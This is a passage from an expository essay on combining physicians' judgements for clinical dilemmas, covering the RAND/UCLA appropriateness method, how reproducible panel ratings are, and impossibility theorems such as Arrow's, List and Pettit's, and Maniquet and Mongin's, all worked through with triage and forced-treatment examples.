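Clinical options can have a natural order without producing single-peaked preferences. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of an emergency at 12 percent and has a cost ratio of 10. Measured in unnecessary referrals, the expected cost is 0.88 for the emergency department and 1.2 for staying at home. If a clinic visit, the middle option, has a cost of 0.2 and catches half of all emergencies in time, its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.12 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.8, the lowest of the three. If the visit catches only a tenth of emergencies in time, its expected cost is 1.28, the highest of the three, and the doctor's preferences are not single-peaked. The doctor's cost ratio is the same in both cases, which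 differ only in how many emergencies the doctor believes the clinic would catch in time.

If all 17 physicians outside the clinic group thought that delay made the visit pointless, the clinic would lose both head-to-head votes by 17 to 8. The first choices would still be split 10, 8 and 7, with the clinic as the median. A researcher who wants to use the median therefore needs to ask for full rankings, or at least for each physician's least favourite option. In other decisions, the options have no natural order, such as when choosing which of three patients gets the last intensive-care bed.

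### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Medicine has an established procedure for taking medians of expert judgements. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to measure the overuse and underuse of medical procedures. It relied on experts because randomised trials often didn't exist or didn't cover the kinds of patients doctors saw. Researchers still use the method, for example to write the *Urinary Retention Evaluation and Catheterization Algorithm for Adult Inpatients*.

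*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate when its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. Researchers first review the evidence and write a list of patient descriptions, usually several hundred and sometimes more than 3,000. One might describe a patient with two diseased coronary vessels, a low surgical risk and severe angina despite the best drug treatment. Each panellist then rates the procedure for each description from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms).

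Panellists complete the first round alone. They then meet for one or two days, and each receives the distribution of everyone's ratings with their own marked. A moderator focuses the discussion on the cases that divided the panel, and everyone then rates the list again individually. Nobody presses the panel to agree. The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding. For instance, panellists may disagree about "mild angina" because some were picturing sicker patients than others, in which case the moderator can split the description in two.

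A median panel rating of 7 to 9 classifies the procedure as appropriate, 4 to 6 as uncertain, and 1 to 3 as inappropriate. If the panel disagrees, the classification is uncertain whatever the median. For a panel of nine, the classic definition of disagreement is at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9.

That definition becomes uneven for panels whose size is not a multiple of three, so researchers in Madrid developed a continuous measure. They take the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, P30 and P70, and compare it with a threshold called the IPRAS, or interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry:

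IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − (P30 + P70)/2|.

The panel disagrees if P70 − P30 is greater than the IPRAS. The adjustment raises the threshold when the middle of the range is far from 5, so ratings clustered near one end can spread more widely before they count as disagreement. The researchers chose 2.35 and 1.5 because these values best reproduced the classic definition's results on earlier panels' ratings.

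Suppose two panels of nine rate whether to hold the psychiatric patient.

| | Panel that agrees | Polarised panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Ratings from 1 to 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Ratings from 7 to 9 | 8 | 5 |
| P30 and P70 | 7.0 and 7.6 | 2.4 and 8.0 |
| P70 − P30 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| IPRAS | 5.80 | 2.65 |
| Classification | Appropriate | Uncertain |

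Judged by the median alone, both panels would have supported holding the patient. The disagreement test distinguishes them, which makes the method better suited to divided panels than a simple majority vote. But nine ratings of 5 would also be classified as "uncertain", just like the polarised panel, and a 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist couldn't decide. The classification alone therefore doesn't show whether the panel was split over values or didn't know.

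The test can also miss a sizeable minority. Fitch and colleagues give an example with 12 panellists, eight of whom rate a procedure from 1 to 3 while the other four rate it 7 or 8. The classic definition counts this as disagreement, but the IPRAS does not, because the range of 3.5 is below the threshold of 3.78. The procedure is therefore classed as inappropriate. Fitch and colleagues prefer this result because most of the panel is at one end of the scale. Their preference is sensible if the four are probably mistaken, but harder to defend if they weigh the patient's interests differently.

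The method would give the same result for the physicians who split 18 to 7. Suppose each of the 18 rates holding the patient at 8 and each of the seven rates it at 2. The 30th and 70th percentiles are both 8, so the range is zero and holding the patient is classified as appropriate without disagreement. The method was designed to ignore a few outlying ratings, but here it ignores 28 percent of them. If one of the 18 physicians changed their rating from 8 to 2, the range would rise to 4.8, above the threshold of 3.25, and the classification would become uncertain.

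### Whether independent panels agree

A classification is of little use as a population reference if another panel of similar physicians would have reached a different one. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*. They drew three panels of nine at random from lists of nominated experts, balancing the mix of specialties, and had each panel rate the same descriptions for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. They did the same for hysterectomy.

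Pairs of heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate for 94 to 96 percent of descriptions, while pairs of hysterectomy panels agreed for 88, 70 and 74 percent. Yet the kappas were almost identical, at 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. A kappa of 0.52 with 95 percent agreement implies that chance would have produced about 90 percent agreement, which happens when panels rarely call a procedure inappropriate. The heart panels agreed much more closely on which procedures were necessary, with a kappa of 0.83.

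Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's classifications to real patients. The share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100 percent between panels, and the share classed as necessary varied by 20 percent. They concluded that the method could help compare groups of patients but should not by itself direct the care of an individual.

Later evidence is similar. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 37 studies and found kappas between panels of 0.52 to 0.83 for coronary bypass surgery and hysterectomy. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999), three panels rated 2,894 descriptions with a weighted kappa of 0.53. When the researchers matched the ratings to 1,020 actual operations, a panel of ophthalmologists and a mixed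 panel that met in person each classed 92 percent as appropriate. A mixed panel that rated by mail classed 70 percent as appropriate and far more as uncertain than the other two panels did. The format may therefore matter as well as who sits on the panel, but the study had only one panel of each kind, so it can't separate the two effects.

Discussion makes panellists agree more with each other, but separate panels may still reach different conclusions. Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, asked four online panels to decide which of 11 features defined "continuous quality improvement", a management approach in healthcare. Disagreement within the panels fell after discussion in 36 of 43 judgements. Agreement between the panels was still low (kappa 0.36), and all four agreed on just five features. The panels were defining a term, so the result is only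 indirect evidence about clinical dilemmas.

Some of the variation between panels comes from their size. If 60 percent of a large population of physicians favours holding the psychiatric patient, two random panels of nine will reach opposite majorities nearly 40 percent of the time, even if every physician has settled views and applies them perfectly. Two panels of 25 will still do so about 26 percent of the time.

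Fitch and colleagues suggest that the method is most reliable when the panel can extrapolate from solid evidence and the outcomes are relatively objective. One panel's 1984 ratings of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a neck artery, held up well even though only one randomised trial existed at the time. Six later trials confirmed its ratings for 44 patient descriptions and refuted none. Those trials could test the panel's expectations about strokes and deaths, but not its judgement of how large a benefit justifies a given risk. Ratings of dilemmas chosen because the values conflict should therefore be among the harder ones to reproduce.

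### Different meanings for the same grade

Taking the median of ratings also assumes that a 7 from one physician means roughly what it means from another. *Grading in Groups* (2016), by the philosopher Michael Morreau, shows how this can fail. Jack and Jill each take two tests, one marked by Mr. Easy and the other by Ms. Measly. Mr. Easy gives a B for anything from 60 percent. Ms. Measly requires 85 percent for a B and may give a D for 65. Jack scores 63 percent with Mr. Easy and 88 with Ms. Measly, so he gets two Bs. Jill scores 89 and 64, so she gets a B and a D. Jack has the better grades, although Jill has the higher total score, 153 to 151.

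Morreau calls a rule for combining grades sound if it always ranks items as the graders' underlying estimates would have, for any estimates compatible with the grades and with what the person combining them knows about the thresholds. A sound rule can exist if all graders share known thresholds. In Morreau's example, two graders use only A, C and F, and each item receives the grade midway between its two grades. This always matches the grade for the average of the underlying scores.

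If each grader's thresholds could be anything, we can infer from a B for one item and a C for another only that the grader prefers the first. The grades then carry no more information than rankings, so Arrow's theorem about combining rankings applies. Morreau proves that with three or more items, no rule for combining such grades can be sound while also handling every possible ranking, always producing a complete comparison, respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding a dictator. This result also requires the underlying estimates to be combined so that the comparison of two items does not depend on a third. The combined grades may therefore fail to reflect any collective view of which item is better.

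The theorem concerns rankings, so it would apply if physicians rated the emergency department, the clinic and home from 1 to 9 and a researcher ranked the three by their medians. But different thresholds can also change the classification of a single option. Suppose nine physicians agree exactly on how far the benefits of holding the patient exceed the harms. Five call that margin a 7 and four call it a 6, so the median is 7 and holding is classified as appropriate. If one of the five scored as strictly as the other four and called it a 6, the median would fall to 6 and holding would be classified as uncertain, even though no one's view of the patient had changed.

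Complete ignorance of the thresholds is an extreme assumption, and Morreau accepts that expert panels are usually in a better position. They can use written definitions, worked examples, checklists and practice sessions in which they compare grades. RAND/UCLA panels define both ends of the scale, discuss difficult cases and rate for an average patient treated by an average physician in an average hospital. These measures make it less likely that two panellists will use the same number for very different judgements.

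Shared definitions can still make a group's judgements worse. In *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence*, Morreau and Lyon (2016) simulated groups of physicians who graded the probability of several disorders as low, medium or high. Each group took the median grade for each disorder and chose the disorder with the highest median, breaking ties at random. Some shared standards made groups worse at finding the most probable disorder than groups with varied standards. For example, if every physician counts 10 to 90 percent as medium, disorders with probabilities of 30 and 60 percent get the same grade and tie. If two of three physicians instead drew the line between low and medium somewhere from 30 to 60 percent, even at different points, the disorders' median grades would differ. Morreau (2020), in *Supergrading*, develops a ranking method that uses such differences in standards.

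The simulation assumes that each disorder has a correct probability, so it doesn't show that varied standards improve judgements about values. Anchoring the scale is also harder for values. A definition can fix "low probability" at less than 10 percent and still leave physicians to judge each patient for themselves. But a definition of "benefits exceed harms by enough to make the procedure worth doing" would have to specify how much is enough, which is part of what the physicians disagree about. Training all 25 physicians to use the same margin would make their ratings easier to combine, but might also remove the difference in values that the researcher wanted to measure.

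Morreau mentions a partial remedy from survey research called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same few cases, and the researcher uses those ratings to correct for strict and lenient graders. A physician who rates every vignette lower than colleagues do may be a strict grader. But if the physician gives lower ratings only when a patient refuses treatment, correcting for strictness would be a mistake, because the physician is probably giving more weight to the refusal.

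## Why case-by-case votes can contradict each other

A panel that decides each case by majority can reach inconsistent answers even if every member's own answers are consistent. This can happen when cases involve the same values, when a rule links one question to another, or when several patients need the same bed.

### Cycles among three values

Suppose three physicians rank autonomy (A), beneficence (B) and nonmaleficence (N), and each always acts on whichever value they rank higher. They face three dilemmas:

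- A patient refuses a treatment that would help (autonomy against beneficence).
- An unconscious patient could have an operation that would probably help but might do serious harm (beneficence against nonmaleficence).
- A patient insists on a drug that is likely to harm him (nonmaleficence against autonomy).

| | Ranking | Refusal | Operation | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | A, B, N | A | B | A |
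| Physician 2 | B, N, A | B | B | N |
| Physician 3 | N, A, B | A | N | N |
| Majority | none | A | B | N |

The physicians on the panel vote two to one to put autonomy above beneficence, beneficence above nonmaleficence, and nonmaleficence above autonomy. These votes form a cycle, so they don't give the panel a ranking, even though each physician has one. Condorcet described cycles of this kind.

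No set of weights can reproduce the panel's three choices. Suppose the values had weights w_A, w_B and w_N, and the panel always favoured the value with the greater weight. Its choice in the refusal case would require w_A > w_B, and its choice in the operation case would require w_B > w_N. Together these imply w_A > w_N, but its choice in the drug case would require w_N > w_A.

The statistical model that Chandak and colleagues fit to physicians' choices has the same limit. They score each option +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for a value it violates and 0 otherwise. For each value v, the difference Δ_v is the first option's score minus the second's. If p is the share of physicians who choose the first option, the model is

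log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ w_v Δ_v, summed over the values.

It predicts a majority for the first option only when the sum is positive. If the majority's choice is listed first in each dilemma, the three sums are w_A − w_B, w_B − w_N and w_N − w_A. These add up to zero whatever the weights, so they can't all be positive.

Larger panels can also cycle, even when the votes aren't close. If nine of 25 physicians rank the values A-B-N, seven B-N-A and nine N-A-B, then autonomy (A) beats beneficence (B) 18 to 7, B beats N 16 to 9, and N beats A 16 to 9. If physicians picked their rankings at random, a panel of three would cycle about 6 percent of the time and a very large panel about 9 percent. Physicians' shared training may make cycles rarer than that.

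A cycle matters most when a single case offers three options, each serving a different value. Whichever option the panel picks, a majority prefers one of the others. If the panel votes in two rounds, the order of the votes decides the outcome, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the first vote is between autonomy and beneficence, autonomy wins and then loses to nonmaleficence. If the first vote is between beneficence and nonmaleficence, beneficence wins and then loses to autonomy.

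### Arrow's theorem and triage rankings

Other rules avoid cycles, but only by giving up something else. Arrow's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it, concerns a finite group of people who each rank the same three or more options, with ties allowed. No aggregation rule meets all five of these conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
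- The result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too (unanimity).
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two (independence).
- There is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer (no dictator).

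Majority voting on pairs of options fails only the requirement of a complete ranking. Unanimity and independence also appear in theorems about other kinds of decision. Unanimity requires that when all raters make the same choice, the collective result is that choice. Independence requires the collective result on an item to depend only on the raters' decisions about that item. In Arrow's theorem, an item is a pair of options, but in other theorems it can be a single question or patient.

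The theorem applies to triage if physicians rank three or more patients and a researcher wants to combine those rankings into one queue. It does not apply to a choice between two patients, for which majority rule works well. A hospital that only has to pick one patient doesn't need a full queue, but if the majority preferences among the patients form a cycle, a majority would prefer a different patient to whichever one the hospital picked.

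The theorem also doesn't apply to urgency levels if everyone means the same thing by them, as Morreau's work on grading shows. Suppose each physician assigns every patient a level from 1 to 5, and the researcher orders the patients by their median levels. With an odd number of physicians, this method satisfies all five conditions, reworded for grades. Levels avoid the problem because a physician who puts one patient at level 1 and another at level 5 has reported more than which patient should go first.

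Cycles can also arise within one physician's judgement. Suppose a physician compares patients on urgency, expected benefit and time already waited, and favours whoever is ahead on two of the three. With three patients, the physician may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Kenneth May proposed this explanation in 1954 for experiments in which individuals' preferences formed cycles. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to such conflicts between moral values, because a value, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way. Her argument is a good reply to the claim that weighing several values must be irrational, but a physician who counts criteria this way can still have cyclic preferences, and would then have no ranking to contribute to the panel.

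### Questions linked by a rule

Contradictions can also appear without any rankings, as in New York law on treating a psychiatric patient over his objection. *Matter of Thomas B* (Appellate Division, Second Department, 2026) restates what the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The patient must lack the capacity to make a reasoned decision about the treatment, and the treatment must be "narrowly tailored" to respect his liberty, taking into account its benefits, side effects and any less intrusive alternatives. The treating physician must make similar findings before the case reaches a judge. According to the New York courts' summary of a state regulation, the physician must find both that the patient lacks capacity and that treatment is in his best interests.

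Under a simplified rule, a physician should treat a patient who objects if and only if the patient lacks capacity and the benefit outweighs the harm. Three physicians accept this rule and apply it correctly.

| | Lacks capacity? | Benefit outweighs harm? | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physician 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Physician 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

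A majority accepts each premise, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen even with much larger majorities. Suppose seven of 25 physicians think the patient has capacity, and a different seven think the harm outweighs the benefit. Each premise passes by 18 to 7, but only 11 physicians accept both, so treatment fails by 14 to 11.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general version the discursive dilemma and compares two ways of handling it. A panel can vote on the premises and derive the decision from them, or vote only on the decision.

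Voting on premises gives the panel reasons that support its decision, which helps anyone reviewing it. It also lets a researcher treat each premise differently. Capacity is partly a question of fact, which a majority of competent physicians may well answer more accurately than a single physician, while weighing benefit against harm requires a value judgement.

But voting on premises can produce a decision that nobody wants. Suppose there is a third condition, that no less intrusive treatment is available, and each of three physicians rejects a different condition. All three would refuse to treat, but each condition passes by two to one, so the panel decides to treat. This violates the unanimity condition on whether to treat, the question that matters most to the patient.

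Voting on the decision can't do that, but it can leave the panel without a coherent explanation. A relative who wanted the patient treated could point out that 18 of 25 physicians accepted each premise. Anyone who votes to treat must accept both premises, so a majority for treatment guarantees a majority for each premise, but majorities for each premise don't guarantee a majority for treatment. Voting on premises therefore leads to forced treatment in every case where voting on the decision does, and in some others. Someone who thinks forced treatment needs an especially strong case has a reason to prefer voting on the decision.

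List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". Each person's answers are complete (they accept every proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No rule always gives the group answers with these three properties while also meeting three conditions:

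- The rule accepts every possible combination of such individual answers (universal domain).
- Everyone's answers count equally (anonymity, as in May's theorem).
- The collective answer on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and the same pattern of votes gives the same answer for every proposition (systematicity).

Systematicity includes the independence condition and adds equal treatment of the propositions.

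The three physicians are enough to prove the theorem for a panel of three. Two accept that the patient lacks capacity, two accept that the benefit outweighs the harm, and two accept "don't treat". Because the three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the panel to accept all of them or none. Accepting all of them is contradictory. If the panel accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "treat", which implies that the patient lacks capacity, a proposition the panel did not accept. The same argument applies to a panel of 25 made up of these three physicians, 11 who answer yes to both premises and 11 who answer no to both, because each of the three propositions then has 13 supporters. For an even number of physicians, List and Pettit use votes in which "treat" and "don't treat" tie.

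### Categories that cannot stay empty

Suppose a hospital has four patients, W, X, Y and Z, and one free intensive-care bed. It must fill the bed, send at least one patient to the ward, and send at least one home. Three physicians each propose a plan.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | Bed | Home | Home | Ward |
| Physician 2 | Home | Bed | Home | Ward |
| Physician 3 | Home | Home | Bed | Ward |
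| Majority | Home | Home | Home | Ward |

Three physicians would each give the one available bed to a different patient. When they vote on one patient at a time, each of the three patients is sent home by two votes to one, so the bed stays empty even though every physician would have used it.

*A theorem on aggregating classifications* (Maniquet and Mongin, 2016) shows that changing the voting rule can help only a little. The theorem assumes at least three categories and at least as many objects as categories. Each rater's classification and the collective one must put at least one object in every category. The rule must accept every combination of raters' classifications that meets this requirement. If it also satisfies unanimity and independence for each object, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one rater's whole classification always becomes the collective one.

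Their proof first shows that the rule can't put a patient in a category that no rater chose for them. Suppose some physicians give W a bed and the rest put W on the ward, but the rule sends W home. By independence, W still goes home if the physicians change their minds about the other patients. Now suppose those who gave W a bed put X on the ward, those who put W on the ward give X a bed, and everyone sends Y and Z home. By unanimity, the rule also sends Y and Z home. Only X is left for the bed and the ward, so one of them is empty, which the requirement rules out.

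A group's influence therefore spreads from one patient to another. Suppose a group of physicians, G, wants W in a bed, everyone else wants W on the ward, and W is given a bed. Suppose also that G puts X on the ward, everyone else sends X home, and nobody puts Y or Z on the ward. Someone has to be on the ward. W has a bed and nobody put Y or Z on the ward, so it must be X, as G wanted. By repeating such steps, Maniquet and Mongin show that whenever G's members agree, G prevails for every patient and every category, whatever the other physicians choose. They call such a group decisive.

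Whenever the physicians divide into two groups, one of the groups is decisive, because W must go where one of them put him. Maniquet and Mongin also prove that if two groups are decisive, the physicians who belong to both form a decisive group. It follows that if a decisive group is split into two parts, one of the parts is decisive. If the first part is not, then everybody outside it forms a decisive group, and the physicians who belong to both that group and the original one are the second part. We can therefore start with all 25 physicians and keep splitting the decisive group until it contains one physician, who decides everything.

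The theorem allows several patients in each category, whereas a single bed must go to exactly one patient, but one physician still always decides who gets it. If a group of physicians, G, gives the bed to W, all the others give it to X, and everyone agrees on where Y and Z should go instead, the collective decision must match exactly one group's choice. Repeatedly dividing the group whose choice prevails leads to that one physician.

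*Classification aggregation without unanimity* (Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, 2023) replaces unanimity with the much weaker condition that every object can end up in every category under some combination of votes. If there are more objects than categories, any independent rule is still "essentially a dictatorship", meaning that one rater determines the result. The rule may swap the categories, for example by sending home everyone that rater puts on the ward. The result also covers two categories, except when there are only two objects. In that case, such as two patients and one bed, a majority can choose who gets the bed and the other patient can go home.

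*Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) shows that letting a rule occasionally leave a category empty doesn't help much either. Suppose each rater independently draws a classification from the same distribution, which favours no category and gives every permitted classification some chance. If a rule decides each object from the votes on that object alone, almost always fills every category, and gives each object a result that varies with the votes, it must nearly always follow one rater, again possibly with categories swapped. Physicians on a real panel see the same notes, so their votes aren't independent, and a rule might do better there than this result suggests.

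### Where the theorems stop

The impossibility depends on the requirement that every category have at least one member. Without that requirement, the hospital could take a majority vote on each patient and assign a fixed default, such as the ward, when no category has a majority. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator.

Whether the requirement holds depends on the institution. Maniquet and Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation Theory Can Entail New Social Choice Results* gives the examples of draft boards that must send some conscripts to every service and charities that must have a chairperson, a secretary and a treasurer. The requirement also holds for a hospital rota that needs somebody on every shift. It does not hold for ordinary triage levels, because an emergency department may have no patients at the most urgent level on a quiet night.

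The answers to separate dilemmas don't constrain each other either. A panel can vote to hold one psychiatric patient and discharge another without contradicting itself, so 50 majority labels for 50 unrelated patients violate none of these theorems. Problems arise when a researcher treats the labels as evidence of one ranking of values, or when a hospital applies them together to patients competing for the same bed.

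### Giving up independence

The most common way to avoid these contradictions is to let the votes on one item affect the result on another. The Borda count does this for rankings. With four patients, each physician gives 4 points to the patient ranked first, then 3, 2 and 1. Suppose one physician ranks the patients W-X-Y-Z and two rank them X-W-Y-Z. X wins with 11 points to W's 10. If the first physician moves X to the bottom, X drops to 9 points and W wins, although no physician has changed their order of W and X.

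Critics of independence reply that the other patients can be relevant. A physician who places two patients between W and X may well see a bigger difference between W and X than one who ranks them next to each other. The main practical objection to the Borda count is that physicians can exploit it, as the first physician might do to get W treated. This is a serious problem for a committee allocating a real bed, but it matters less for a research survey, where no patient's treatment depends on the answers.

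For classifications, Cailloux and colleagues describe a rule that treats each complete plan as a single option and chooses the one with the most votes. Every plan a physician proposes fills the bed, so the winning plan does too. But there are 24 ways to put one of four patients in the bed and divide the others between the ward and home, leaving neither empty. Even with 25 physicians, the winning plan could have only two votes. In the example with three physicians, each proposed plan has one vote, so a tie-breaking order chosen in advance determines the winner.

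Voting on premises also gives up independence, since the decision to treat no longer depends on the votes about treatment. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. One physician may judge the patient's capacity first and use that to decide about treatment. Another may be more certain that forcing treatment on this patient would be wrong, and conclude that the case for incapacity must be weaker than it looked.

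### Restricting the preferences a rule must handle

Majority voting gives consistent results if the physicians' preferences have enough structure, for example if they are single-peaked. With three values, this means the values can be put in an order where no physician ranks the middle one last. The three physicians who ranked autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence don't have single-peaked preferences, because each value comes last for one of them.

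*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) gives a similar condition for linked questions, called unidimensional alignment. The condition holds if the raters can be arranged in a single line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of raters, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that person's.

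Suppose one physician thinks that the patient lacks capacity and would benefit from treatment, another accepts only the lack of capacity, and a third accepts neither. They can be ordered from most to least willing to override the refusal. On each question, a majority agrees with the physician in the middle, who thinks that the patient lacks capacity but should not be treated. The physicians in the earlier example can't be ordered this way, because physicians 2 and 3 object to treatment for opposite reasons.

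A researcher can check for alignment in the votes but can't guarantee it beforehand. Discussion may help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes makes people's preferences more single-peaked. But a reference built after discussion would describe physicians who had talked the case through, and they may decide differently from their colleagues in practice.

### Leaving some cases undecided

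A higher voting threshold prevents contradictions but leaves more questions unanswered. Suppose the panel votes on k linked propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, and accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. List and Pettit report that the accepted propositions are then always consistent. For capacity, benefit and treatment, k is 3, so a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes, or at least 17 of 25. The same threshold rules out cycles among three values. Each physician's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds.

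A consistent result can still be unreasonable. In the example with 25 physicians, both premises have 18 votes and pass, while "don't treat" has 14 and remains undecided. If the researcher also accepts whatever follows from the premises, the panel endorses a treatment that most of its members reject.

Requiring a supermajority can also leave many questions unanswered. Chandak and colleagues found that in 24 of their 50 dilemmas, neither option had more than 70 percent of the votes. A rule requiring 18 of 25 votes would leave all 24 undecided. If 50 questions were logically linked, the threshold would be 98 percent, so a single dissenter could block any answer.

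Allan Gibbard studied Arrow's theorem without requiring ties to be consistent, so W can tie with X and X with Y while W ranks above Y. The only rules that remain require every member of a fixed group to agree before the panel ranks one patient above another, which gives each member of the group a veto. Filmus notes a similar result for two premises and a conclusion. If a rule satisfies unanimity and independence, the panel accepts a proposition only when every member of some fixed group does. If the group is the whole panel, all physicians have equal power, but any one of them can block treatment that the other 24 support.

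Researchers building a population reference can leave cases undecided more easily than a hospital can, since no patient is waiting for the answer. They can also keep the vote shares. Meng (2025), in *Continuous Classification Aggregation*, studies classifications in which an object can belong partly to several categories. With at least three objects, every independent rule that meets Meng's other conditions is a weighted average of the individual classifications. In the hospital example, an equally weighted average gives W, X and Y one third of the bed each. The shares add up to one full bed, and no physician is a dictator. These shares summarise the panel's disagreement faithfully, but the hospital can't use them to decide which patient to move.

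### Treating raters or options unequally

The simplest way to guarantee consistent answers is to let one person give them all. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which a designated person decides only when the group's votes contradict each other, and others can appeal. Many organisations work this way, and a hospital could give the role to a senior consultant. But in a population reference, that person would use their own values to settle the cases on which the panel's votes contradicted each other.

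A rule can instead favour some options, for example by refusing treatment whenever the votes on the premises conflict with the vote on the decision. Like the two-thirds rule for holding a patient, such a rule adds a value judgement that the physicians' votes don't contain.

Even when independence is not required, it is sometimes impossible for a rule to treat all raters alike and all objects alike. *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation*, by Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, shows that with at least three categories and more objects than categories, no such rule exists if the number of raters is divisible by any whole number from 2 up to the number of objects.

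Three physicians and four patients meet that description, and their votes show why. W, X and Y each have one vote for the bed and two for going home, so swapping any two of them changes only which physicians cast which votes. A rule that treats physicians alike and patients alike must therefore put W, X and Y in the same category. Z can fill only one more, so at least one of the three categories stays empty. With 25 physicians, the theorem doesn't rule out equal treatment for four patients, but it does for five, since five equal groups of physicians could each favour a different patient. A lottery would give W, X and Y the same chance of the bed, but a researcher who must record a single plan has to favour one of them.

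## Agreement on a decision without agreement on the reasons

Physicians on a panel can all make the same choice while disagreeing about both the facts and the values behind it. The unanimity condition, which few people would object to, still requires the collective result to match that choice. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives nobody else a reason to adopt the choice.

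### Two physicians who withhold referral

Suppose two physicians assess the same patient with chest pain, and neither refers him to the emergency department. Physician 1 thinks an emergency is very unlikely. Physician 2 thinks one is likely but considers an unnecessary referral five times worse than a missed emergency, an extreme view that keeps the arithmetic simple. A researcher who wants a collective probability and cost ratio could average the physicians' numbers in at least two ways.

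| | Probability of an emergency | Cost ratio | Referral threshold | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.09 | No |
| Physician 2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.83 | No |
| Mean probability, mean cost ratio | 0.375 | 5.1 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Mean probability, mean threshold | 0.375 | 1.2 | 0.46 | No |

Averaging the cost ratios leads to a referral that neither physician wants. Averaging the thresholds restores their answer.

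The two methods measure costs on different scales. Averaging the cost ratios counts an unnecessary referral as 1 unit for both physicians. A missed emergency then counts as 10 units for physician 1 and 0.2 for physician 2, so physician 1's concern dominates the average. Averaging the thresholds is the same as giving each physician 1 unit to divide between the two errors. Physician 1 puts 0.91 of it on the missed emergency, physician 2 puts 0.17, and the average is 0.54. Since cost ratios don't compare one physician's concern with another's, choosing a scale means deciding how much each physician's concern should count.

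Averaging the physicians' probabilities and thresholds never overturns a unanimous decision about referral, because if every physician's probability is below that physician's threshold, the mean probability must be below the mean threshold. This is an advantage only if the unanimous decision should stand.

### Mongin's premises

Economists call the unanimity condition for preferences the Pareto principle. Mongin considers an observer, such as a policymaker, who has to decide whether to adopt a preference that everyone in a group shares. The argument has three premises:

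- The observer needs reasons for ranking the preferred option above the other.
- People's preferences are not in themselves such reasons.
- The observer may rely only on people's preferences and on their reasons for them.

The observer's reasons must therefore come from the members' own reasons. Physician 1 withholds referral because the patient is probably well, and physician 2 because missing an emergency matters less than making an unnecessary referral. Each rejects the other's reason, and under the third premise the observer has no way to choose between the two, so the physicians' agreement justifies neither withholding referral nor referring the patient.

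The first premise is hard to deny if a population reference is meant to guide anyone. Mongin supports the second by pointing out that a preference may express only a taste, or that people may not have thought about the consequences. For example, everyone may want a new bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. Physicians' preferences usually rest on more than taste, but then the observer's reason comes from the professional judgement behind the preference, not from the preference itself.

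The third premise is easier to challenge in medicine, where an observer can often check the facts. Suppose hospital records showed that 5 percent of such patients have an emergency. Both physicians would still decide not to refer, since 5 percent is below both thresholds, and the researcher would have a good reason to record that answer. If the records showed 70 percent, physician 1 would refer and physician 2 would not, and they would disagree in the same way at any agreed probability between 9 and 83 percent.

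The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a similar test, which Metschl calls "robust" unanimity in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*. Each person keeps their own values but reconsiders the options using everyone else's probabilities, and the agreement counts only if they would all still choose the same option. The physicians' agreement fails this test because physician 1 would refer at physician 2's probability of 70 percent.

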